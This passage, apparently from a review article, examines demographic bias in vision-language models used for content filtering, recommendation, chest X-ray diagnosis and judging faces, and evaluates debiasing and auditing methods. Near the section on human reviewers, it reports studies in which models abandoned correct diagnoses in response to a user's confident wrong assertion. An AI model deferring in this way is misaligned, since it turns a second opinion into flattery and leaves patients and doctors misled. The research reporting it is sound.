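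| CLIP with 17 concepts | 5.5 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The second filter flagged women's web pictures 28 times as often as men's. It did not flag pictures indiscriminately, since it flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people. Leu and colleagues covered random parts of pictures and measured how the filter's score changed. Women's faces seemed to affect the score most. In one picture, the score depended mainly on a woman's face, although the man beside her was wearing much less.

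Some of the 18.5% may have been flagged correctly, since the web collection had loose entry rules and Leu and colleagues mention flagged pictures with a "more sexually explicit tone". But that is a poor explanation for the COCO results, where the filter still flagged women more than six times as often. Leu and colleagues did not measure how much real pornography each filter missed, so their audit can't show which filter is best overall.

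All three filters flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people (8.4% against 1.9% for the second filter on web pictures). The audit therefore does not support the claim that such filters disproportionately flag Black people's bodies, though it doesn't refute the claim for other filters. It also compared skin tones without separating women from men, so a different gender balance in the two groups could explain part of the gap. Each filter made most of its mistakes on children or on people aged 15 to 29.

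The audit is over two years old and did not test any social network's filter. But filters of the second type are still available, and NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* documentation describes one for cleaning datasets.

Another approach is to give a generative vision-language model written rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses separate rules for pornography, suggestive pictures and non-sexual nudity. The rule on suggestive pictures covers sexual intent that the model infers from "poses, context, or partial nudity". This leaves a lot to the model's judgement, and it could misclassify a trans man's photograph of his chest surgery scars as suggestive.

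*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where queer people who work in AI raised this kind of worry. Four of them spent half an hour on an imaginary filter for sexual pictures. They expected it to remove harmless posts by drag performers and transgender creators, and to lead others to censor themselves. Leu and colleagues saw something similar in their results. The filters flagged pictures of only a few men, but many of these men looked feminine or otherwise unconventional. Leu and colleagues did not count the men who looked this way, and the workshop tested no real filter, so neither source gives an error rate for LGBTQ people.

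The audit did not cover disability either. The nearest evidence comes from text filters. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial ones and found that they relied heavily on words that name groups. They tended to miss coded hate speech against LGBTQ and disabled people, while removing harmless posts that contained words such as "gays" or "Muslims". An image filter has no such words to use, so these results are a poor guide to how it would treat a photograph of someone with a prosthetic leg.

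### When a recommendation costs someone money

A bad recommendation is a minor nuisance for most people, but the stakes are high for those whose income depends on being seen. In the invented example, the second group's exposure falls from 45% to 22%. If sales fall in proportion to exposure, its sellers lose about half their income, even though their products are as good as those of other sellers. A wrongful flag can be worse, because it cuts a seller's exposure to zero at once. Participants in the workshop complained that creators often can't find out why a platform removed a picture or get anyone to reconsider.

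Biased recommendations can do more harm when they affect access to jobs, housing and credit. A social network that puts adverts beside similar pictures might show a hospital's advert for surgeons mostly beside pictures of men, and so mostly to people who look at such pictures. The evidence for this kind of effect comes from older systems. Herlihy and colleagues cite a 2014 study of online adverts in which women were less likely than men to see adverts for high-paying jobs. They also cite research on discrimination in housing and credit, but their own tests cover neither. None of this evidence shows what effect adding a vision-language model would have. The people affected would find it hard to supply that evidence, because a woman who never saw the surgeons' advert wouldn't know that she had missed it.

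## Medical, hiring and other decisions about individuals

A hospital or an employer usually needs a yes or a no, whereas a recommender only has to put pictures in order. To get a yes or a no from a model's score, the hospital or employer sets a threshold. For example, a hospital might refer only the patients who score above it to a specialist, and an employer might interview only the applicants who do. Somebody may review the result before anyone acts on it. A generative model's "yes" or "no" also depends on a kind of threshold, though users usually can't see or adjust it.

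### How one threshold treats two groups differently

Suppose a model scores X-rays for a lung disease. In each of two groups, the scores of healthy and sick patients follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the sick patients' average is 1.5 higher. The groups differ only in that everyone in group B scores 0.5 lower. With t as the threshold and Φ(z) as the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z,

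missed cases = Φ(t − average score of the sick)

false alarms = 1 − Φ(t − average score of the healthy)

A threshold of 0.7 for everybody gives these results:

| Group | Average, healthy | Average, sick | Missed cases per 100 sick | False alarms per 100 healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.5 | 21 | 24 |
| B | −0.5 | 1.0 | 38 | 12 |

The model distinguishes sick from healthy patients equally well in both groups. In either group, a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one about 86% of the time. This probability is called the AUROC, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. But the model misses nearly twice as many cases in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.2 would give it the same error rates as group A without changing the model.

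### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Researchers have measured such errors best in chest X-rays, because hospitals have released large collections with diagnoses and patients' details. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) mainly tested CheXzero, a dual encoder. Its developers further trained OpenAI's CLIP on X-rays paired with doctors' reports. CheXzero diagnoses by comparing an X-ray with sentences such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia".

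The test data came from five collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam, two of which recorded race. On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero roughly matched or outperformed three radiologists in accuracy, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.94 for three conditions. But its rates of missed cases differed more between groups than the radiologists' did, especially between Black women and White men.

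In the largest collection, MIMIC, from a Boston hospital, the model more often classified sick patients as healthy if they were female, Black or aged 18 to 40. This error was even more common among patients in more than one of these groups, such as Black women. Among women, the error rate differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. In the Spanish collection, the gap between women and men exceeded five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings.

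The comparison with radiologists is less certain than it looks. Yang and colleagues report P values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, but these seem to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same X-rays. More resampling would make them even smaller without adding any patients. The 666 X-rays may include only about 36 from Black patients, who make up about 5% of the full Stanford collection.

CheXzero's embeddings also contain information about race. A simple classifier trained on them identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while radiologists looking at the same X-rays did little better than chance. This doesn't prove that the model uses race in its diagnoses. Vision-language models are also not clearly worse than older ones, since a conventional model of similar accuracy had larger gaps between groups on Boston test images but generally smaller ones on the other four collections.

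### Whether the model or the threshold is at fault

In Yang and colleagues' results, groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms, as group B does in the example. That suggests a problem with the threshold, and a much larger study supports this. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, built 117 chest X-ray models by adding a simple classifier to each of nine image encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP 2. Each model had one threshold for all patients, which the researchers chose so that it caught 80% of cases in a separate set of images. They then compared racial groups within each hospital:

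| Result | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race gap in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant race gap in missed cases | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant race gap in false alarms | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |

A model that raises fewer false alarms for a group may also miss more of that group's findings. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model raised 13 false alarms per 100 X-rays for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28 for White patients. But it detected only 50 of every 100 findings in the Hispanic or Latino patients, compared with 70 in the White patients.

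These results conflict with Yang and colleagues' findings on missed cases by race, and part of the reason may be statistical. The Boston collection has nearly six X-rays per patient, and X-rays of the same patient are not independent evidence. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled patients' races at random, so that any gap was due to chance. Tests that counted each image separately still found a "significant" gap in false alarms 52% of the time, compared with 5% for tests that resampled whole patients. Yang and colleagues appear to have resampled images rather than patients, which would make their margins of error too narrow.

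However, a gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The typical race gap in AUROC in Boston was 0.060, and it would have needed to reach about 0.082 to be significant, even before correcting for the number of tests. The study also found that ranking did differ by age in many models, so thresholds can't explain every gap. For skin cancer, it found no significant difference by skin type, but it had only 689 test images of the darkest skin.

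The cause of the false-alarm gap remains unclear. The gap was about as large with an encoder with random settings as with the nine trained ones, and training encoders on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group didn't reduce it. It therefore probably comes from the hospitals' images, patients or labels, or from the classifiers trained on that data. CheXzero has no such classifier, so the finding may not fully apply to it.

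### General-purpose models as radiologists

Doctors can also show an X-ray to a general-purpose model and ask what is wrong. Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, asked three commercial models whether X-rays showed particular conditions. For pulmonary oedema, or fluid in the lungs, the results were:

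| Model | Missed cases per 100 | False alarms per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96 | 2 or fewer |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 76 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest AUROC of the three models for this condition (0.84), but it missed nearly every case because it hardly ever answered "present". A hospital that chose a model by AUROC alone would therefore select GPT-5.4, even though it missed more patients than the other two.

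Differences between women and men were mostly small. The largest was for enlarged hearts, where Gemini raised about 60 false alarms per 100 women without the condition and 51 per 100 men without it. Haupt and colleagues didn't test race.

In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) gave 286 quiz cases from a radiology journal to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each case had eight versions, which differed only in the race and sex stated in the written description of the patient. They conclude that the models are biased, because ten of 216 comparisons between racial groups were statistically significant. But at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about 11. Four of 72 comparisons between sexes were significant, which is also about what chance would produce. The experiment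 is therefore weak evidence of bias, and it can't detect bias that comes from the image.

### When a model fails everyone equally

A model can perform similarly across groups and still perform badly for all of them. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested five open models on chest X-rays balanced by sex and age. They found no significant difference between women and men or between age groups, and didn't test race. But two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision, missed all 432 collapsed lungs. Qwen2.5-VL wrote that "the lung fields appear to be fully inflated" in one of these cases.

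Two other models found 38% and 67% of the same cases. The better of these, Lingshu, builds on the same Qwen model, so further training can apparently fix the fault. However, HuatuoGPT-Vision, which is equally specialised, still had it. Making the model ten times larger raised the detection rate only from zero to 4%.

*FairLLaVA* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that write X-ray reports. It found that a version of Qwen had the smallest gaps by race and age, but Qwen's reports scored 16.1 for quality, against 34.3 for the paper's own model. A buyer who looked only at the gaps might choose Qwen despite its lower quality score.

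### Judging people by their faces

Vision-language models also judge character from photographs. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied 43 CLIP models and found that they had learned people's first impressions of faces. According to a summary by Girrbach and colleagues, these included impressions of traits that nobody can see, such as trustworthiness. The more consistently people agreed on an impression, the more strongly the models reproduced it, although a widely shared impression can still be wrong. Models trained on more data reproduced impressions more faithfully.

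Bias in how models judge faces is easy to mismeasure, because photographs of different groups can also differ in pose, lighting and expression. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, varied these separately in artificial faces. CLIP's judgements were most extreme for Black women, but facial expression affected its judgements more than age did. If one group in a study happened to include more smiling people, researchers could therefore mistake the effect of smiling for bias. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues control for such differences by editing only the face in real photographs.

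In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) instead changed how attractive the same person looked. They started with photographs of 462 people in identical clothes and made a second version of each with a selfie app's beauty filter. In each of 91 scenarios, seven open generative models then chose between two answers, such as "confident" and "insecure" or "doctor" and "nurse". Each model answered 12 times per picture and scenario, with the options in different orders.

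The filter significantly changed the answers in about 84% of the scenarios, averaged over the models (the abstract gives 86%). For 33 pairs of good and bad traits, it made the good trait significantly more likely in 91% of the tests. These effects varied widely in size. The table gives averages across the seven models for four of the pairs.

| Answer | Original photograph | With filter |
|---|---|---|
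| Confident, not insecure | 45% | 80% |
| Professional, not amateur | 35% | 65% |
| Trustworthy, not untrustworthy | 63% | 79% |
| Honest, not sleazy | 77% | 81% |

The models' choices also varied with gender. On average, they chose "doctor" over "nurse" for 63% of pictures of men and 37% of pictures of women. Nobody in the photographs wore a white coat, which might have suggested a doctor.

The models had to choose an answer even though the pictures gave no evidence for one, so the figures don't show how the models would rate someone whose CV they were also given. The filter tends to make people look younger, which may explain part of its effect.

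### Laboratory tests and real decisions

None of these studies observed a model making decisions about real patients or job applicants. Haupt and colleagues note that none of their three models is approved for clinical use, but they worry that doctors may use them anyway. Gulati and colleagues say that companies are increasingly adopting such models for recruitment, but they cite a 2019 newspaper article about Unilever's use of AI to assess job interviews, published years before any of the seven models existed.

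The face studies show that the models have a bias that could prevent someone from getting a job, but they don't show how many employers use such models, or whether insurers, welfare offices, border agencies or child protection services do. A documented case would need to identify the model, the decision it affected and the people harmed.

### What a human reviewer can correct

An organisation that uses such a model can reply that a person makes the final decision, but how much this helps depends on which cases that person sees. If doctors in the Boston example look only at X-rays that the model flags, they can remove the false alarms for both groups, but they will never see 50 of every 100 findings in the young Hispanic or Latino patients, or 30 of every 100 in the White patients. Reviewing every X-ray would solve this, but it would take up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

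Reviewers also need their own way to check the answer. A radiologist can look at the X-ray, and the radiologists in Yang and colleagues' study had smaller gaps than CheXzero, which suggests that they could correct some of its errors. However, they worked independently of the model, so the comparison can't show whether they would have kept their own view after seeing its answer, particularly if it came with an explanation as fluent as Qwen's.

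The model may also defer to the reviewer. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* (Mehda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test in which a user confidently asserted a wrong diagnosis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned a correct answer in 46% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%. Medical models such as LLaVA-Med did so in more than 95%, although some of those failures were failures to follow instructions. These are old models, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's agreement as a second opinion once it has been given the doctor's opinion.

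Human review is probably weakest for judgements from faces. A manager who checks whether an applicant looks "professional" sees only the same photograph the model used. Gulati and colleagues cite decades of research in which people credited attractive strangers with unrelated good qualities. The manager is likely to agree with the model because both have the same bias.

### Facts that can be checked

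A second scan or an operation can usually show whether a bone is broken, so researchers can count a model's errors, compare groups and improve the model. Kale and Bajwa, for example, had reason to doubt some of the diagnoses they used, which software had extracted from doctors' reports. Some of the X-rays also showed lungs that doctors had already treated. So they repeated the test on 432 X-rays in which radiologists had outlined the collapsed lung, and the same two models missed it in all of them.

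A second scan cannot show whether a stranger is trustworthy. Researchers can compare a model's answers with people's ratings, but a perfect match would mean only that the model had reproduced the raters' first impressions. An employer who wants to know whether a woman pictured at a bus stop is a competent doctor can check her licence and references.

Predicting criminality from a face has the same flaw, even though convictions seem to provide correct labels. Convictions depend partly on whom the police arrest, and photographs of convicted people may differ from other portraits in lighting, clothing or expression. A model could use these differences to predict the labels accurately without learning anything about how a person behaves. Even if the model were more accurate, or its errors were equal across groups, an employer or a border officer would still have no valid reason to act on its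 predictions.

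## Methods for reducing bias in the models

A fairer model could give better results for a search such as "doctor", but it still couldn't tell from a face who is a criminal. Developers can try to reduce bias, or "debias" a system, at six points between the training data and the results page. The point they choose determines what access they need and whether they need pictures labelled by gender, race or age.

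| Where the method acts | What it changes | Access needed | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The mix of pictures and captions | The data, and the computers to retrain the model | Usually |
| Model weights | The numbers the model learned in training | The weights | Usually |
| Query | The query's words or its embedding | The text encoder, or at least its output | Depends on the method |
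| Internal features | Signals inside the model linked to a group | The model's internal calculations | Yes, to find the features |
| Generated words | The probability of each next word | The model's internal calculations | Yes, in the method below |
| Final ranking | The order of the results | The list of results | Usually, or a substitute for them |

A company that uses a closed model over the internet can reorder the results and add instructions to prompts. It can also edit query embeddings if the service returns them, but it can't change the weights or the internal features.

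### Changing the data or the weights

Skewed captions are one cause of bias, so the most direct remedy is to correct the training data. This is expensive, and Burns and colleagues found with their captioner that balancing the data is not enough. A dataset with equal numbers of women and men can still pair women with handbags and men with motorcycles.

Retraining an existing model costs less than training a new one but can ruin it. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* reports an attempt to retrain CLIP so that nobody could guess people's gender from its similarity scores. In the most extensive version, which had no safeguard for accuracy, the model's accuracy on a standard image-recognition test fell from 66.5% to 6.6%, and gender skew in its search results nearly tripled.

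Smaller changes to the weights can work better. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative models in which training a small set of added weights gave the best balance between reducing bias and preserving ability. Deleting the weights most closely linked to bias did much more damage.

### Removing gender from the query

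Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, leave the model alone and edit the query's embedding. Their method needs no training and no labelled pictures. The developer embeds phrases such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", puts the results in the columns of a matrix A, and computes

P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The second term gives the part of a vector that lies in the directions of A's columns. Multiplying a query's embedding by P, an operation called projection, removes that part.

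Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and A had a single column, (2, 1), pointing towards "man". Then AᵀA = 2² + 1² = 5, and

P = [ 0.2 −0.4 ; −0.4 0.8 ]

with the semicolon separating the rows. If the embedding of "doctor" is (0, 5), P turns it into (−2, 4), which is at right angles to (2, 1). The picture embeddings stay the same, but their cosine similarity to the query changes:

| Picture | Similarity to "doctor" before | After |
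|---|---|---|
| Male doctor, (1, 3) | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Female doctor, (−3, 1) | 0.32 | 0.71 |

The two pictures now tie. But if the query "female doctor" has the embedding (−4, 3), P turns that into (−2, 4) as well. The two queries then have the same embedding, so adding the word "female" doesn't change the search results.

Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SANER*, measured this loss with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder. Without projection, every picture showed the gender named in the prompt. With projection, only 58% of the pictures for prompts such as "a photo of a female doctor" showed women, and 79% of the pictures for the male versions showed men. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) presents a newer method and includes a similar check. Search engines need one too, because a user who types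 "Black woman doctor" after the ordinary results left her out would be badly served by a method that discards "Black woman".

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so projection keeps most of a query's meaning. However, "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman" share a meaning, roughly "a photo of a person", and projection removes that too. Chuang and colleagues therefore add a calibration step, which adjusts P so that pairs such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" end up close together.

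Calibration helped in the hair-colour test, in which models tend to misclassify blond men. Plain projection lowered the large CLIP model's accuracy on its worst group from 72.8% to 71.1%, while projection with calibration raised it to 76.1%.

For image search, Chuang and colleagues used MaxSkew@1000, which measures how far the most over-represented group exceeds an equal share of the top 1,000 results. On queries such as "a photo of a smart person", debiasing reduced the smaller CLIP model's gender skew from 0.206 to 0.102, roughly equivalent to going from a 61–39 split to a 55–45 one. The larger model's gender skew hardly changed, from 0.206 to 0.200, but its racial skew fell from 0.768 to 0.461.

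### Learned tokens and SANER

*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* proposes adding two learned tokens, vectors that don't correspond to real words, to the start of a query. During training, a second network predicts a person's gender from the similarity scores between their face and a set of queries. The tokens are adjusted to make these predictions less accurate, so the method requires faces with gender labels.

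Used alone, this training cut gender skew by 69% but made search less accurate. The share of captions for which CLIP found the right picture in its top five results fell from 85.9% to 64.2%. Combined with ordinary contrastive training, it cut skew by 52%, and the search score rose to 88.5%. That score probably exceeded the original 85.9% because the contrastive training used the same photo collection as the test.

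SANER is designed to keep a gender that the user asks for. It works as follows:

1. Take a caption such as "A woman is eating salad" and replace the gendered word, giving "A person is eating salad".
2. Pass the neutral caption's embedding through a small added network, which corrects it.
3. Train that network to make the corrected embedding equally similar to "A woman is eating salad" and "A man is eating salad".
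4. Penalise large changes to the original captions' embeddings and poor matches with their pictures, so that queries keep their meaning.

The method needs lists of gendered words but does not need people to be labelled. In the Stable Diffusion test, it kept the requested gender every time. The table shows Hirota and colleagues' MaxSkew@1000 scores, multiplied by 100, for searches of FairFace portraits.

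| Method | Gender, adjectives | Gender, occupations | Race, occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 22.9 | 33.7 | 57.4 |
| Learned tokens | 12.3 | 29.9 | not tested |
| Projection | 15.4 | 37.4 | 75.3 |
| SANER | 8.9 | 14.5 | 45.7 |

For occupations, SANER's improvement is comparable to moving from a 70–30 gender split to 58–42. Projection made both occupation figures worse. The learned tokens helped much less with occupations than with adjectives, perhaps because they were trained with only ten adjectives, whereas SANER was trained with about 170,000 varied captions. SANER also reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, only slightly, from 65.4% to 65.2%. All of these results come from SANER's own developers, and an independent comparison was less favourable.

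### How equal treatment can mean more harm

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili and colleagues applied these three methods to the models they had already tested for harmful labels. Their results for calibrated projection on the smaller CLIP, using FairFace, show the danger of judging a method by one number:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gender skew in crime labels | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| Racial skew in crime labels | 1.81 | 2.95 |
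| Faces given a crime label | 8% | 28.2% |
| Faces given a word for a weak character | 15% | 63.0% |
| Faces given a word for a cold character | 62% | 45.4% |

Skew here means max skew, the gap between two groups' rates as a fraction of the lower rate. The bottom three rows are harm rates. After projection, the model gave crime labels to women and men at almost equal rates, but to far more of both. Assuming equal numbers of women and men, about 5% of one gender and 11% of the other received crime labels before projection, compared with about 27% and 30% afterwards.

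A method can lower max skew by treating the better-off group worse, because max skew depends only on the ratio between the groups.

The paper doesn't establish why crime labels became so common. The harmless labels may have named people's race and gender, as in OpenAI's 2021 test. If so, projection would have removed much of what made "White woman" a good match for a picture of a White woman, and "criminal" could have scored higher.

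The rise occurred in more than one model. The table below summarises the paper's results for crime labels across CLIP, OpenCLIP and both sets of test images. The last column shows the smallest and largest change in the share of people given a crime label.

| Method | Comparisons | Gender skew fell | Racial skew fell | Change in crime labels, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 12 | 9 | 3 | +3 to +20 |
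| Learned tokens | 8 | 5 | 2 | −2 to 0 |
| SANER | 8 | 4 | 5 | −2 to +4 |

Projection increased crime labels in all 12 comparisons. It usually lowered gender skew but raised racial skew. The other two methods did less damage, but neither lowered skew reliably. The paper's tables don't show that debiasing generally reduces harm, or that learned tokens generally achieve the largest reductions in racial skew for crime labels, though its text makes both claims. Some figures for character words are identical for different models, which suggests copying errors, so the crime figures are better evidence.

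A method can also reduce harm while increasing skew. When the developers of the learned tokens repeated OpenAI's test, crime labels became less common for all seven racial groups. The rate fell from 26.9% to 14.9% for White faces and from 2.7% to 0.1% for Indian faces. White faces had about ten times the Indian rate before and about 150 times afterwards, although both groups were better off. (Animal labels rose slightly for some groups but stayed below 1%.)

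A developer should check the harm rate for each group and reject any method that makes any group's rate much worse. Deleting a label such as "criminal" from the list is simpler and works better than any of these methods.

### Switching off group-related features

An and colleagues' method, DebiasLens, acts inside the model. They train a network called a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each embedding as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one picture. They then use labelled faces to look for features that are active for nearly everyone in one group but not for other groups, such as a feature that responds to women. The method sets the strongest of these to zero, rebuilds the embedding from the rest and blends it with the original:

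new embedding = α × rebuilt embedding + (1 − α) × original embedding

A higher α removes more bias but also more of the model's ability. For CLIP's image encoder, the results were:

| α | Gender skew (× 100) | Accuracy on ten easy kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 99.5% |
| 0.6 | 14.2 | 97.5% |
| 1 | 10.6 | 59.1% |

An and colleagues chose a setting of 0.6. When they applied it to the text encoder, gender skew for occupations fell from 33.5 to 16.2, close to SANER's result.

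The method is presented as interpretable because a developer can see which features it switches off. The paper's control experiment weakens that claim for gender. In the image encoder, with α at 1, skew was 10.5 with the gender features off and 10.6 with random features off. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from rebuilding the embedding, whichever features the developer removes. The claim has stronger support for race, where skew was 43.5 with the race features off and 57.6 with random ones off.

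Finding where a model represents gender doesn't necessarily show where to intervene. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly six layers of the generative model LLaVA-1.5 affected its answers about gender and occupation, then weakened each one. Weakening the second most influential layer barely changed the bias score, and the correlation between a layer's influence and the effect of weakening it was only 0.33. Six layers are too few to settle the question. Zhao and colleagues also warn that weakening the visual layers may have changed the score only because the model could no longer process the image properly and answered "no" by default.

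### Averaging the answers of a generative model

A generative model chooses its own words, so a method can also act on their probabilities. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, do this by asking, in effect, what the model would have written about someone of another gender or race:

1. They use 1,000 labelled pictures per group to find the direction in the model's visual representation that separates, say, women from men.
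2. When a user submits a picture, they shift its representation along that direction. This creates a "counterfactual" version without editing the picture itself.
3. For each next word, they calculate probabilities from both versions, at the layer where the two disagree most.
4. They combine the two sets, giving more weight to the version that is more certain about a word, and exclude words that the original version considered very unlikely.

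In a simplified example with equal weights, the model gives "doctor" a probability of 70% for a picture of a man and 40% for its counterfactual version, which average to 55%. For a matching picture of a woman, the two probabilities are reversed, so the average is also 55%.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on pairs of pictures that differ in the person's gender, with questions such as whether the person is a lawyer or a legal secretary. Their bias score, which reflects how much the answer depends on gender, fell from 23.2 to 7.9 for LLaVA-1.5, from 15.7 to 4.1 for Qwen3-VL and from 16.2 to 9.1 for InternVL2. Accuracy fell from 77.7% to 76.0% for Qwen3-VL and rose slightly for the other two models. These results may slightly overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers chose the strength of the shift separately for each model and test, using a tenth of the test's questions.

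Asking a model to be fair worked much less well. Telling the models to remove any bias from their first answers raised the bias score for two of the three. Asking them to explain possible biases before answering lowered the score for all three, but reduced Qwen3-VL's accuracy by nearly eight points.

When asked which person was a terrorist, LLaVA-1.5 originally chose Black people 39% of the time and White people 12%. With the new method, it chose each of four racial groups between 21% and 29% of the time. These rates are more equal, but as with the crime labels, the problem remains that the model labels people as terrorists based on their faces, when it should decline to choose.

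### Other pictures and other models

A method that reduces bias in one test often reduces it much less in another. Tokens trained on the face dataset UTKFace reduced gender skew by 35% on UTKFace but by only 8% on FairFace. Tokens trained on FairFace, a larger dataset, transferred better, reducing skew by 69% on FairFace and 37% on UTKFace.

Bias is harder to reduce in photographs of whole scenes. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older methods, including calibrated projection, on FACET, a collection of photographs of people doing various jobs and activities. The methods reduced CLIP's gender skew only from 0.478 to between 0.456 and 0.460. They might reduce it just as little in a photo library or on a stock-photo site.

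Han and colleagues' own method reduced it to 0.053. The method first checks whether a query's best match depends heavily on group characteristics. If it does, the method briefly retrains the query's encoder to favour a balanced set of results, then resets the encoder before the next query. The method barely changed age skew on FACET, which went from 0.744 to 0.742. Setting it up also requires labelled faces, and the retraining would require a lot of computation on a busy search engine.

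Han and colleagues report that ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.4%, and say that selective correction resolves the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. But selective correction probably doesn't account for all of that rise, because their method also uses a larger, more accurate CLIP to guide the brief retraining, and the smaller model may be learning from it. The older methods did not use a larger model as a guide, and projection lowered accuracy to 65.1%.

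Results also vary by model. Projection reduced the smaller CLIP's gender skew in crime labels on FairFace but raised the larger CLIP's from 0.23 to 1.09. DebiasLens worked better on the text encoder of one CLIP model and on the image encoder of another. Because each model arranges its embeddings differently, a developer who replaces the underlying model has to prepare the correction again and repeat the tests. Nearly all the results for search come from versions of CLIP, so they may not apply to the newest embedding models.

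### Re-ranking the results

A search engine can leave the embeddings biased and correct the order of the pictures. A common method, maximal marginal relevance, fills the page one place at a time, giving each remaining picture the score

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × greatest similarity to a picture already chosen

The setting λ ranges from 0 to 1, and a value of 1 keeps the original order. Suppose λ is 0.9, the first result for "doctor" shows a man, and similarity counts as 1 for the same gender and 0 otherwise. Another image of a man, with a relevance of 0.30, scores 0.17, while an image of a woman, with a relevance of 0.28, scores 0.25 and ranks second.

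*Using Image Fairness Representations in Diversity-Based Re-ranking for Recommendations* (2018) adapts this method by comparing images on learned demographic features, and suggests that users could choose the setting. Fixed categories such as skin tone and gender miss many other differences between people. *Generalized People Diversity* (2024) therefore describes a system that learns a broader representation of diversity, based on how people perceive it.

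Re-ranking can only use the images already in a collection. In *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019), dark-skinned people made up an average of 9% of the top results for occupations with one method and 15% with another. Both figures were low mainly because the collection contained few images of dark-skinned people.

Critics can object that re-ranking hides the model's fault. The embedding of the doctor's photograph remains too close to "nurse" and may still cause her to be mislabelled in another product. Re-ranking also doesn't help with police searches, because adding people from other groups to the results would only put more innocent people under suspicion.

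Re-ranking can help users even when the model's embeddings remain biased, because users see only the results. A woman who searches for pictures of doctors benefits from finding some who look like her on the first page, whether or not anyone has repaired the model. Re-ranking also keeps working when the company changes models, provided the company can still estimate the relevant characteristics of the pictures. This argument is convincing for image search and recommendations, as long as the company continues to test the embeddings in its other products.

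Re-ranking also has the best evidence from real use. After live experiments with skin tones, Pinterest adopted the methods in a system with hundreds of millions of users. They act on both the earlier choice of candidates and the final order. The company uses the skin tones in pictures to assemble the results, but not to train its ranking models. The studies of projection, learned tokens, SANER, DebiasLens and counterfactual decoding report only laboratory tests. Silva and colleagues at Pinterest don't treat re-ranking as a complete solution, and suggest that future work should also make the underlying embeddings fair.

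## What a rigorous audit must test

A correction that reduces bias in one model can increase it in another, so an organisation buying a product needs tests of that product. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, done to hold someone accountable. An experiment that measures bias with no product or consequence in view doesn't meet that definition.

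### Auditing a hospital's camera search

Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that searches its security footage by description. Nurses would use it to find confused patients who have wandered off, and guards would use it to look for suspected thieves. The audit could go as follows:

1. Define the use and the people affected. The hospital writes down who may search, for what reasons, and what staff may do after a match. Patients, visitors and employees all appear in the footage, and few of them had a say in it.
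2. List the harms. The search could miss a patient in a dark car park or send a guard after the wrong visitor. Patients' families, night cleaners and disabled people may think of harms that managers would not, so the hospital asks them before it designs the tests.
3. Choose images and queries. Volunteers walk past the hospital's own cameras by day and night. The queries come from past incidents ("man in a hospital gown"), with some that nobody should make ("suspicious person").
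4. Choose the measures and the limits. For missing patients, the measure might be how often the right person is absent from the first 20 results. For thefts, it might be how often the search returns an innocent person. The hospital sets the largest gap between groups that it will accept before it sees any results.
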